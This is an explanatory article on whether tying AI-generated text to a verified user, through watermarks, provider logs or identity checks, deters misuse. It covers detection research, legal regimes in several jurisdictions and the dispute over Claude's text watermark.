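# Tying AI-generated text to a verified user: does it deter misuse?

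## How a generated text could be traced to a person

Identity binding lets someone trace an AI-generated text to the account that requested it, and from that account to a person whose identity the provider has checked. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently for anyone who asks, and once a user copies the text elsewhere, readers can't see who requested it. A provider could make the text traceable with a hidden mark in it, a record of what was sent to whom, identity checks on customers, or a combination of these. Supporters hope such measures would help catch people who use AI for fraud, harassment or propaganda, and deter others. Opponents expect determined offenders to evade them while everyone else who writes with AI loses some privacy.

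Several of the parts needed to trace a text to a person already exist. Providers hold account details and chat histories, and courts have ordered them to hand over both. Since August 2026, EU law has also required providers to mark what their models generate (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). But Google and Anthropic say their text watermarks identify the model, not the customer.

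### From a letter to a culprit

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a letter that claims to be from a pension fund and tells readers they can collect a forgotten payment for a small fee. The letter is about 400 tokens long, or roughly 300 English words, where a token is the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. The person copies the letter out of the chat and posts it under an invented name on a forum for retired people, some of whom pay the fee.

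An investigator who has only the posted text has to trace it to a model, then to an account, and then to a verified person. That person then has to face some consequence.

Researchers usually call the first link detection and the second attribution. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as inferring whether a given service generated some content, and attribution as inferring which of its users did. The experiments used images, but one can imagine the same scheme for text. The provider assigns each user a distinct string of bits at registration and embeds it in everything that user generates. To trace a text, the provider recovers the embedded string and names the user whose assigned string matches it best.

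Tracing a text to a user allows responses that detection alone does not. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives the example of a ChatGPT-powered bot that runs romance scams. A messaging platform that detects the watermark can ban the bot, but the scammer then moves to another platform. If the messages revealed the account used to generate them, the provider could cut off the scammer's access to the model, or a victim could go to court.

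Whether an account can be traced to a person depends on what the provider collected. OpenAI lists a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history among the data that governments request. A name typed into a sign-up form is weak evidence of who the user is. A payment card is better evidence because a bank issued it, though cards get stolen. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a company verifies a customer's legal identity before or during access, ties the account to a person more reliably.

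Some responses require more of the chain than others. A provider can close the pension fraudster's account without learning the person's name. A lawsuit or prosecution needs the name, a court with jurisdiction over that person, and evidence beyond the watermark, because somebody else may have used the account or posted the letter. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a watermarking method, advises against using detection as the only evidence in high-stakes cases. *PURA* (2026), which presents another, warns against punitive decisions based on a watermark alone.

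### How word choice can hide a mark

A language model works from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. According to Cohen and colleagues, GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, and the model builds the word "watermarking" from "water", "mark" and "ing". At each step the model assigns every token a probability, given the text so far. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The words "grey" and "overcast" are both likely to come next, and "sugary" is not. A random number determines which likely word appears, and the choice matters little to the reader.

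A watermark replaces that random number with one that only looks random. The provider feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a scrambling function, whose output anyone with the key can compute again later. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, the method behind the marks now in use. A version cut down to a single round runs as follows:

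1. The software draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities.
2. The key and the preceding tokens fix a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate, as if by coin toss.
3. The higher-scoring candidate goes into the text, and chance breaks ties.

When the two candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 three times in four. When both draws produce the same word, it scores 1 only half the time. A mark therefore depends on having different words to choose from, and a sum or a line of computer code offers far fewer choices than prose.

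To check a text, the holder of the key recomputes every token's score and takes the average, which is about one half for unmarked text. Suppose that in the pension letter the two draws differed at one step in five, which raises the average to 0.55. About 220 of the letter's 400 tokens then score 1, compared with 200 expected by chance. The standard deviation, the typical variation from chance alone, is √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10, so the excess is two standard deviations. In a 100-token note, the excess and the standard deviation would both be 5, so the mark would be hard to tell from chance. The full method generally uses 30 rounds per token, which gathers more evidence, but it too is less reliable on short or predictable text.

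Measured detection rates for a letter of this size are middling. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account at the developer. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, it caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. At the 400-token rate, more than four in ten such letters would pass as unmarked, and the investigator's trace would fail at the first step. The deployed systems may do better or worse, but outsiders lack the access to measure them.

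SynthID-Text as published is a zero-bit watermark, which shows only whether a given key was used. A multi-bit watermark also carries a short message, such as an account number. Twenty-eight binary digits could number the 180 million monthly users that ChatGPT reportedly had when Cohen and colleagues wrote. However, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *XMark* that existing methods recover such messages much less accurately from short texts. A provider could instead give every account its own key and check which one matches a suspect text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company could tell this from a single shared key. But the provider would have to try millions of keys on each text, which Cohen and colleagues consider too slow for widespread checking.

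### Three places to keep the link

A mark in the wording stays in the text when someone copies and pastes it, so only this kind of mark could reach the forum with the pension letter. Checking for it requires the secret key or permission to use a detector that holds the key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview, open to eligible bodies such as regulators, law enforcement, news media and researchers. Each company's key works only for its own models. An investigator who does not know which chatbot wrote the letter has to check with one provider after another, because a negative result from one does not rule out the others.

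Metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file, is much easier to check. Content Credentials, which follow the open industry standard C2PA, are signed metadata that record where a file came from and how it was changed. Anyone with a compatible tool can read them, and Anthropic offers a free one. But a screenshot or a format conversion can remove them, and text pasted into a forum doesn't bring the file's metadata with it, so this method can't trace the pension letter.

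The remaining place is the provider's output log, its record of which account received which text. With such a log, the text needs no mark. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) defines ideal attribution by a record of this kind, a "ledger" of prompts and responses that can be added to but not altered, and judges watermarks by how faithfully they represent it. The drawback, as Dathathri and colleagues note, is that somebody has to store and search everyone's conversations.

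US investigators have already traced a text to an account in this way. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and responses, and the government obtained a warrant for data on the account behind them, including names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI apparently replied with a spreadsheet. In a later lecture, *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) infers that the company can probably search for every account that entered a particular prompt, though it has not disclosed its exact capabilities.

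The pension letter would be a harder case. The administrator had told the agent which service to ask and had supplied prompts as well as responses, whereas the forum post offers neither. heise's *Precedent* reports that investigators could identify the suspect from personal details revealed in the chats, including seven years living in Germany, so the ChatGPT data was not decisive.

An investigator using this route needs legal authority and must act quickly. In its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2025) asks US authorities for a subpoena, court order or similar process before it releases account details, and for a warrant before it releases the content of chats. The request must identify the account "unambiguously", which a copy of the letter could do only if a search turned up a single match. The company also warns that it may not keep records unless an agency asks it to preserve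 them. A pensioner who lost money could try a civil subpoena, but OpenAI (2026) says it notifies the user before disclosure where legally possible and appropriate.

Governments are using these channels more often. By Pfefferkorn's count, OpenAI received 71 requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and 309 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 for the first half of 2026. The totals do not separate requests that began with a piece of text from those that began with a known suspect.

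### What the link is for

Arguments about marking AI text often confuse deterrence with other aims that call for different designs. Deterrence has to work before a fraudster sends a letter, so it depends on how likely they think they are to be traced. A secret mark therefore deters nobody, but a well-publicised one might deter people even if it often fails.

Identifying the person responsible after misuse works just as well if users don't know their text can be traced. However, it must single out the correct account, because a mistake puts an innocent customer under investigation.

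A detector can show readers that a machine wrote a text without using any account information, but only if the readers, or the platforms they use, run it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the victims of a romance scam would check for a watermark, and retired people on a forum seem no more likely to. Even a reliable label would do little to help them recognize the fraud, since a genuine pension fund may draft its letters with the same chatbot.

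### Who is doing the misusing

Deterrence also depends heavily on whom the provider hopes to stop. Casual misusers, who act alone on ordinary accounts without much planning, leave the most complete chain of records linking them to the text and have the most to fear from being traced. For example, a lawsuit covered in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* alleges that a man used ChatGPT to generate false clinical reports about an ex-girlfriend and sent them to family, friends and colleagues. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give the chat logs to the plaintiff's lawyers.

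Organised fraudsters treat accounts as disposable. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, OpenAI acted in August 2026 against an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used the chatbot for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. OpenAI banned the existing accounts and blocked new registrations, a sensible precaution against a group that can sign up again. Such a group can also borrow or buy other people's identities, or switch to an open-weight model, which leaves no account to trace.

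If a state-backed group generated the text, even a perfect trace might lead to an official whose own government will never hand them over, although the trace could still support a ban or a public accusation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who sought help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI took the requests as evidence of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

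### Four positions

Advocates of full traceability want the provider to embed an account identifier in the text and verify the person behind the account. Others would mark only which model produced the text, so that people can recognise machine writing without exposing the user who requested it. A third group would verify customers and rely on the provider's records, without altering the text. Defenders of anonymity oppose linking the text or the account to a legal identity, because they think the link endangers more people than it protects.

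These camps weigh privacy and accountability differently, but they also disagree about three matters of fact. The first is whether 400 tokens are enough to identify one account among millions, and whether the mark would survive a rewrite and resist forgery. The second is whether people misuse a service less when they know it can trace them. The third is who besides the fraud investigator could trace a text to its author.

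## The case for writing the account into the text

If the provider had encoded an account number in the wording of the pension letter, it could have read the number from the forum post. That would have narrowed the search from perhaps 180 million users to one account, without the forum's cooperation or the original prompt.

A mark that identifies only the model is much less useful, because a pensioner who learns that ChatGPT wrote the letter still doesn't know who sent it. Xu and colleagues consider this kind of mark, a zero-bit watermark, insufficient to prevent misuse such as "fake news, phishing emails, and fraudulent reviews." They want the provider to be able to trace the text to the account that generated it.

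Advocates also answer the fear that strangers will identify writers. Zhu, Huang and Wan (2026), in *QuantileMark*, point out that an outsider who extracted an identifier could not match it to a person without the provider's private user database. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* also recommends anonymising or encrypting the embedded message. These precautions protect a writer from other readers, but not from the provider or anyone who can compel the provider to disclose its user data.

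The last step in the argument is that customers may decide not to misuse the service if they know its text can be traced to their account wherever they paste it. The watermarking papers mostly leave this step implicit. Their experiments measure text quality and how well a detector recovers the message, so they can't show whether anyone was deterred.

### PersonaMark and its successors

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *PersonaMark*, made an early attempt to give every user a separate mark. They were concerned about misuse of customised models. For example, someone might use a chatbot that imitates a famous television host to campaign for a politician or produce pornography, or a drug company's in-house model could help somebody make new psychoactive drugs. They want companies to "trace such activities to specific users or employees and hold individuals accountable".

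PersonaMark hides the mark in grammar instead of word choice:

1. The model drafts several candidates for the next sentence.
2. A parser reduces each candidate to its grammatical skeleton, a string of labels such as subject, verb and object.
3. A scrambling function combines the skeleton with the user's ID and returns 0 or 1, as if by coin toss.
4. The software discards the candidates that score 0 and keeps the best of the rest.

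To trace a text, the provider scores its sentences with each user's function. Nearly all of them score 1 under the right user's function, compared with about half under anyone else's. Swapping a word for a synonym usually doesn't change the skeleton, so the mark should withstand light editing. Zhang and colleagues report a detection score of 0.97 after replacing 40% of the words, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

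They also claim a large gain in text quality. Their headline figure is a perplexity of 2.74, compared with 12.32 for an earlier watermark. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and lower values usually indicate more fluent writing. But that comparison comes from the model with the widest gap of the four they tried. On another, the figures were 2.10 and 3.81.

Later designs mostly went back to word choice, encoding a number in it, and target a wider range of misuse. For malicious or copyright-infringing text, *DERMARK* (2025) is meant to determine "which user generated it with which LLM". Zhu and colleagues add misinformation, toxic content and corporate compliance. *SAEMark* (2025) aims to answer "which specific user or system generated this text?" It does this by choosing among passages the model has already written, so it works even for a company that rents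 its model from someone else. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues note that commercial watermarks already exist and that practical uses increasingly call for user IDs or timestamps. These papers cite the harms as reasons to build the method, but none traces a real fraud from the text to the culprit.

Giving each user a different mark creates a fairness problem, which Zhu and colleagues discuss. Many earlier schemes divide the vocabulary into groups and favour the group that matches part of the user's number. Suppose the model gives one word an 80% chance of coming next. A user whose number matches that word's group gets natural text and a clear mark. Another user's number may match a group of unlikely words, which leaves that user with clumsier text, a weaker mark, or both.

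QuantileMark instead lays the possible words along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. It divides the line into four equal stretches, one for each pair of binary digits, and outputs the word at a random point in the stretch that matches the next pair in the user's number. The likely word fills three stretches and part of the fourth, so it usually appears whichever user is asking. Averaged over all possible user numbers, the model's original probabilities are unchanged.

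The account number embedded in a text can now be long enough for a mass-market service. A 32-bit message can number 4.3 billion accounts. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovered the complete 32-bit message from 89.8% of 200-token texts, compared with 20.8% for an earlier method.

### Where the users are already known

The case for tying text to a user is strongest inside an organisation that runs its own model. *PURA* cites insiders' misuse of privately deployed models as one reason to embed the user's identity, the time and the model version in a text.

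Suppose a drug company has 2,000 employees, who each use its in-house chatbot through a work account. One of them asks it to summarise an unpublished trial, and the summary turns up on an investors' forum. The company already knows who holds each account, so it needs no further identity check. It also controls the model, the key and the detector, so it can use PURA's most accurate form of checking. Giving every employee a different mark takes 11 bits, whereas ChatGPT's users would need 28.

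PersonaMark's settings show how much the size of the group matters. Zhang and colleagues generated sixteen sentences at a time, roughly the length of the pension letter, and set a threshold that a text of that length can reach only if every sentence scores 1. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the wrong user's function would reach that threshold about once in 65,536 tries. There would be about a 3% chance that some innocent colleague in the drug company also matches, while about 2,700 strangers would match among 180 million chatbot users.

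Deterrence is also more plausible in the workplace, because an employer can tell all staff about the mark on their first day and can discipline or dismiss a leaker without having to find a court with jurisdiction.

Even here, the company could instead search its own output log for the leaked summary. The mark is most useful when the company would rather not store every conversation, as might be the case at a law firm or a hospital. It cannot trace a leaked document that the model did not write, and it identifies only the account, which a colleague may have used at an unlocked computer.

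### Marking the risk instead of the person

A public chatbot could mark its text with a risk level instead of the user's identity. Chen, Ya and colleagues (2026) propose two marks in *Account Risk-Based Watermarking of Generative AI Content*. One shows that AI generated the content, and the other encodes the risk level, which the provider works out from the account's past behaviour and the current prompt. A platform that detects the second mark could add a warning to the content or let its users filter it.

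Four risk levels would fit into two bits, so this mark should be much easier to recover from a short text than an account number. It would also let the forum act on the pension letter at once, without asking the provider for a name. But it would not help anyone find the fraudster, and a gang that opens new accounts as fast as it loses them could avoid building up a bad record. A crime novelist with a long history of violent prompts might be rated a higher risk than the gang. The mark would also reveal a provider's private suspicion of a customer on other platforms where the customer's writing appears, and the customer might never learn of it.

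### China's labels and logs

Chinese law comes closest to tying AI-generated content to a verified person. The central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect in January 2023 and cover software that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service. Providers may not offer publication services to anyone they have not verified.

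The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) added detailed labelling duties from 1 September 2025. Article 5 requires each file's metadata to include a hidden label with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. It does not require the user's name. Article 10 forbids anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing a label, or supplying tools for doing so.

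Article 9 of the Measures lets a provider supply output without a visible label if a customer asks for it, as an artist might for a picture. The provider must first spell out the customer's responsibilities, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Both the Chinese text and the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* specify that these logs include information about the recipient. The file must still carry the hidden label, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a review by the Oxford China Policy Lab.

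Together these duties could lead from a file to a person:

1. An investigator reads the provider's name and the content number in the metadata.
2. The provider looks up the number in its logs and finds the account that received the file.
3. The provider retrieves the phone number or identity card behind the account.

The Provisions require providers to support official inspections with data and technical help, so the authorities can ask them for information. The second step is less certain because neither document requires providers to file their logs by content number, although they could easily do so. The official who presented the Measures said they should make it possible to determine, among other things, "who generated it."

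For the pension letter, the first step would fail because pasted text carries no metadata, and the fraudster would delete any visible notice. The regulator considered hidden marks within the text itself but left them voluntary because they were technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. Chinese law requires the verified identity that the watermarking papers assume, but not the durable mark that they propose.

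Reports of enforcement do not yet show labels being used to trace content all the way to a user. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) that major AI services labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months. It also cites a university research team as saying that the time needed to trace responsibility in one cross-border fake-news investigation fell from an average of 72 hours to 12. Xinhua credits the hidden labels with revealing which tool made the content and how it spread, but does not report that they led anyone to a user.

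In an earlier case, the police did identify the culprit. Geopolitechs describes how a person identified only as Xu used an app's AI feature on 10 March 2025 to write a story about a celebrity's ruinous gambling losses. The police announced their findings four days later, and Xu received eight days' detention. This was almost six months before the labelling duties began. Geopolitechs does not explain how the police found Xu, but Xu had spread the story on several platforms, so the accounts used for posting may have been enough to identify the culprit.

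OCPL's review of the first ten months describes sweeps against platforms, penalties for people who spread AI-made falsehoods, and a trade in tools that strip labels. It describes no case in which a hidden label or a provider's log identified the user. The ChatGPT warrant in the United States is a clearer example of records leading to an account, and it involved no label.

### What India's identifier identifies

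Since 20 February 2026, India's rules have required synthetic media to carry a "unique identifier" where technically feasible, but it identifies the service rather than the user. The rule's purpose is to "identify the computer resource of the intermediary", as the human rights group WITNESS quotes it in *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026). The rules cover audio and visual material, so they would not apply to the pension letter. The ministry's guidance confirms that they exclude pure text, as the law firm Nishith Desai Associates explains in *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026).

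Users can still lose their anonymity in another way. Services must warn users that their identity may be disclosed to the victim if they make prohibited material, such as forged documents or sexual images of people who did not consent. The information portal Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* adds that a service should preserve its logs as evidence when it suspends an account, and that any disclosure must follow due process. WITNESS objects that the rules do not require a service to notify users first or let them contest the identification. It also warns that nothing stops a government from compelling a service to match the identifiers to individual accounts. If a service's records allow that match, an Indian label could be traced to a user in much the same way as a Chinese one.

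In April 2026 the ministry proposed a continuously visible AI label that would also apply to text, according to Rediff's *AI-Generated Content* (2026). With such a label, the forum's readers would know that a machine had helped write the pension letter, but an investigator could not use it to identify who had asked for the letter.

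## The case for marking the model and leaving the user out

Some supporters of marking want a mark to show only that a machine was involved, as India's proposed label does. They want to inform readers, and OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) gives the aim as "context about the content they see online". The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives the purpose of the EU's rules as helping people recognise AI content and so reducing deception. An account number would not help with either aim, because readers couldn't match it to anyone. It would only give the provider another way to track its customers.

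Leaving out the account number also makes the mark easier to detect. A yes-or-no detector can pool the evidence from every word in a text, whereas a multi-bit scheme has to divide the same evidence among the digits of the number. Mistakes usually do less harm too, because wrongly reporting that a chatbot wrote a text doesn't implicate an innocent customer, though it could still lead to a student being falsely accused of cheating.

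Google has marked Gemini's text in this way since 2024 and Anthropic has marked Claude's since August 2026. Both use versions of SynthID-Text.

### A tournament between words

The single-round version of SynthID-Text described earlier has one match between two candidate words. The full method runs a knockout tournament, with a new set of scores for each round.

Suppose the model is writing the pension letter and has reached "You can now collect your". Three words could come next, and the key gives each of them a score in every round:

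| Word | Model's probability | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Round 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unclaimed | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| forgotten | 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| missing | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A three-round tournament needs eight entrants, so the software draws eight times from the model's probabilities. It might draw "unclaimed" four times and the other two words twice each.

1. In the first round, "forgotten" beats "unclaimed", "missing" beats "unclaimed", and "unclaimed" meets itself and goes through. The last match is a tie between "forgotten" and "missing", which "forgotten" wins on a coin toss.
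2. In the second round, "unclaimed" beats one "forgotten" and "missing" beats the other.
3. In the final, "unclaimed" beats "missing" and goes into the letter.

When the detector later averages the letter's scores, "unclaimed" contributes 0, 1 and 1. The preceding words are different at the next token, so the scores change and "unclaimed" gains no lasting advantage.

With the usual 30 rounds, a tournament played out in full would need more than a billion draws per token. The software instead calculates how each round shifts the probabilities. If a word has probability *p* and score *g*, and *S* is the average score of all the words weighted by their probabilities, the word's probability after the round is

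*p* × (1 + *g* − *S*).

In the first round above, *S* is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the probability of "unclaimed" falls from 50% to 25%, while "forgotten" rises from 30% to 45% and "missing" from 20% to 30%. A different key would give different scores, but averaged over all possible keys, *g* and *S* are both one half, so *p* does not change on average. Researchers call this setting, with two words in each match, non-distortionary. Letting more than two words compete in each match strengthens the mark but loses this guarantee.

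The formula also shows why predictable text carries so little of the mark. When one word has all the probability, *S* equals that word's score, so the round leaves its probability unchanged. Anthropic's example is the word after Newton's *Principia*, which can only be "Mathematica".

Nemecek and colleagues explain that the guarantee covers only one response at a time. If a provider uses one fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt are more alike than they otherwise would be, so providers have to vary the random seed.

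The calculation uses no information about the user, so if every customer shares the same key, the pension letter carries the same kind of mark as anyone else's letter.

### The dispute over Claude's marks

Anthropic disclosed its marks in August 2026 by updating its help pages. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg took this quiet disclosure as a sign of legal compliance rather than a feature launch. The marks have no visible label, and users cannot turn them off. They also apply outside Europe, as Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) reported on 11 August. Three days later, Anthropic said it had no durable way to limit the marks to one region.

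The marks now cover text from current Claude models, including text generated through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic has also added them to many older models, but on some of those the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how random the word choice is.

Users reacted angrily. Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions with thousands of participants and press reports of cancelled subscriptions. A tool that claimed to remove the mark collected more than ten thousand stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The complaints came down to four claims:

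- the mark makes Claude's output worse, especially its code;
- it secretly identifies the user;
- it is so easy to remove that it is useless;
- it is so hard to remove that nobody can escape it.

The last two can't both be true, and published experiments support neither. The mark generally survives light edits but not a thorough rewrite.

Anthropic says that no one could recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat from the watermark or its key. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that outsiders can neither confirm nor refute this. They sort the disputed claims by the evidence that would settle each one. Anyone can inspect the text to check Anthropic's statement that it inserts no hidden characters, and that statement has held up. To test whether Claude writes worse with the watermark, researchers would need matching outputs with and without it, which only Anthropic can supply.

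The dispute over tracing is harder to settle, because releasing more outputs would not reveal whether customers have separate keys. An auditor would have to see how many keys exist, who holds them, how often the company changes them and whether customers share them. Auditors inspect key management in other security-critical fields, but Nemecek and colleagues find that no auditor has that access here, so a user worried about being traced can rely only on the company's denial.

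There is no evidence that Anthropic's denial is false, and the company would gain little from lying, since a provider that stores customers' chats already has a simpler way to find out who received a text. But the denial covers only the keys Anthropic uses now, and the company could change them later without users being able to tell. This is the weakest point in the case for model-only marks, because users have to take their main advantage over account marks on trust.

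Users who wanted to contest a result would face a similar problem. Anthropic calibrates its detector and decides who may use it, so people who think it has wrongly flagged their writing would have to appeal to Anthropic itself. Nemecek and colleagues want accredited auditors, published error rates and a way to dispute findings without relying on the vendor alone. They also point to experimental marks that the public can check with a published key but cannot forge. These would at least end the provider's monopoly on detection.

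### Whether the mark spoils the output

The complaint that marking lowers the quality of text is easier to test. Google served marked text to some Gemini users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked text. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. However, Google ran the comparison itself and published only the overall results.

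Nemecek and colleagues ran their own tests on the two open-weight models they had used to measure detection. They gave each model 500 open-ended questions and generated three answers to each. One was marked, one was unmarked but used the same random seed, and one was unmarked and used a different seed. Comparing the two unmarked answers shows how much ordinary runs differ, which provides a baseline for the effect of the mark. Another language model then compared unlabeled pairs of marked and unmarked answers, judging each pair in both orders.

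For code, they used 364 programming problems and generated ten solutions of each kind per problem. They then ran the solutions against reference tests.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity due to the mark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity due to a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Judge's preference for marked prose (0.5 = no preference) | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| Marked code that passed its tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
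| Unmarked code that passed its tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |

On prose, the mark made no more difference than changing the random seed did. All the prose results fell within limits that Nemecek and colleagues set before the tests.

The results for code are less reassuring. Gemma did as well with the mark as without it, but Llama's score fell by 3.1 percentage points, which is too much to attribute to chance. The uncertainty range for that loss extends slightly beyond five points, the limit that was set in advance for a negligible loss. A programmer would probably not notice a three-point loss in everyday use, but it is hard to reconcile with a general promise that the mark has no effect.

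The mark in code was also almost undetectable. When the detector compared one marked and one unmarked solution, it scored the marked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the solutions were identical character for character with and without the mark. Most solutions were also very short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

The EU rule that AI output must be detectable covers code as well as prose. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the mark where an exact output is required, which protects the code but leaves little of the mark to detect. No provider has published how much of its output goes unmarked for this reason.

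These tests used English prompts, two models far smaller than the commercial ones, and a machine to judge the prose, so they can't show how Claude or Gemini behaves. They are still evidence against the claim that a watermark must damage all the text it marks.

### What the EU and California keep out of the mark

A voluntary code sets out how providers can meet the marking duty in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission (2026) lists 266 signatories as of 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

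The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Free-form text means bare characters, such as the words in a chat window or on a web page. The pension letter, at 400 tokens, is long enough to need a watermark, but a 100-token text message from the same fraudster would be exempt. Text inside a container such as a PDF or a Word document needs signed metadata as well as a watermark.

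The Code encourages providers to record the name of the AI system, the company and the time of creation in a file's metadata, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information. If such information is strictly necessary, or if the user asks for it, the Code recommends storing it separately from the AI label.

Logging is optional, and a provider cannot rely on it alone. A provider that logs content to recognise it later must record only the outputs, give users control over what it stores and for how long, and delete the log once it is no longer needed for that purpose. The European Commission says that nothing in this part of the Code creates a general commitment to log, monitor or retain prompts. China's rules, by contrast, require some logs that include the recipient.

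These limits apply to logs that providers keep for detection. They do not stop a provider from keeping ordinary chat histories for other reasons, and US investigators obtained data of that kind with the ChatGPT warrant. A mark that reveals only the model can therefore still help an investigator by showing which company to approach for further information.

The Code gives readers less than its purpose suggests. Providers must normally let the public use their detectors for free if the public may see the content. But for free-form text, they may restrict access to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results are less reliable and could mislead people. The Code describes this restriction as temporary. For now, the retired people on the forum have no right to check the pension letter with the provider's detector, even though the case for marking the model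 rests on what readers need to know.

Forums and other platforms may find the marks more useful after 2 February 2027, the deadline for signatories to make their detectors work together. One option is a public "signpost" in the content that shows which provider's detector to use, so an investigator wouldn't have to try each company's detector in turn.

The AI Act also requires a visible label on some AI text, but whoever publishes the text must add the label, and a fraudster would leave it off. The requirement covers AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

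California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature passed in 2024, distinguishes between marking a system and marking a person. "System provenance data" describes the system that made the content. "Personal provenance data" includes personal information and any details of a device or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. Large providers must offer a free detection tool that reports system provenance data but withholds personal provenance data. They may not retain any personal provenance data found in content that people submit to the tool.

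The Act covers images, video and audio, so it would not apply to the pension letter. It also requires hidden disclosures to include a unique identifier where feasible. As in India, that identifier could lead to a customer if the provider's records linked the two.

### Signatures that authors choose

C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, offers a way to name an author without forcing anyone to be named. Suppose a genuine pension fund uses a chatbot to prepare a letter as a PDF:

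1. The software writes a set of statements about the file, such as when it was made and that a generative model made it. C2PA calls these assertions.
2. It computes a hash of the content, which is a short string of characters that changes if the content changes.
3. It signs the assertions and the hash with a private key.
4. It packs all of this into a manifest, which travels inside the file. A certificate in the manifest identifies the owner of the key.

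The recipient's software recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. It then checks the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against a list of trusted issuers. If someone had changed the fund's phone number in the PDF, the hash would no longer match.

The signature normally belongs to the company whose software made the file. When Claude generates an image, for example, the credential shows that Claude was involved and, according to Anthropic, contains no information that identifies the customer.

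Authors who want credit can add an identity assertion, an optional extension to C2PA that the Creator Assertions Working Group maintains. The pension fund would sign with its own credential, or through a service that has already verified its identity. This second signature also covers the hash of the content, so a fraudster can't copy it from a genuine letter to a fake one.

Pasted text loses all of this information because the manifest is stored elsewhere in the file. The EU Code allows for this and does not call for metadata on free-form text.

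As a workaround, recent versions of the C2PA standard allow the manifest to be written in invisible characters and appended to the text. Unicode, the system that gives every character a number, includes 256 "variation selectors" that normally adjust how the preceding character looks. There is one for each possible value of a byte, so a string of them can encode a whole manifest. These characters can survive copying and pasting if the receiving website doesn't remove them, but anyone who knows about them can delete them in seconds.

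Hidden marks may also alarm people. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in 2025 users found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output and suspected a secret mark, though OpenAI attributed the characters to a quirk of training.

A voluntary signature helps honest authors far more than it hinders dishonest ones, because a fraudster can choose not to sign. A pension fund that signs its letters can prove they are its own, which protects its name and its customers.

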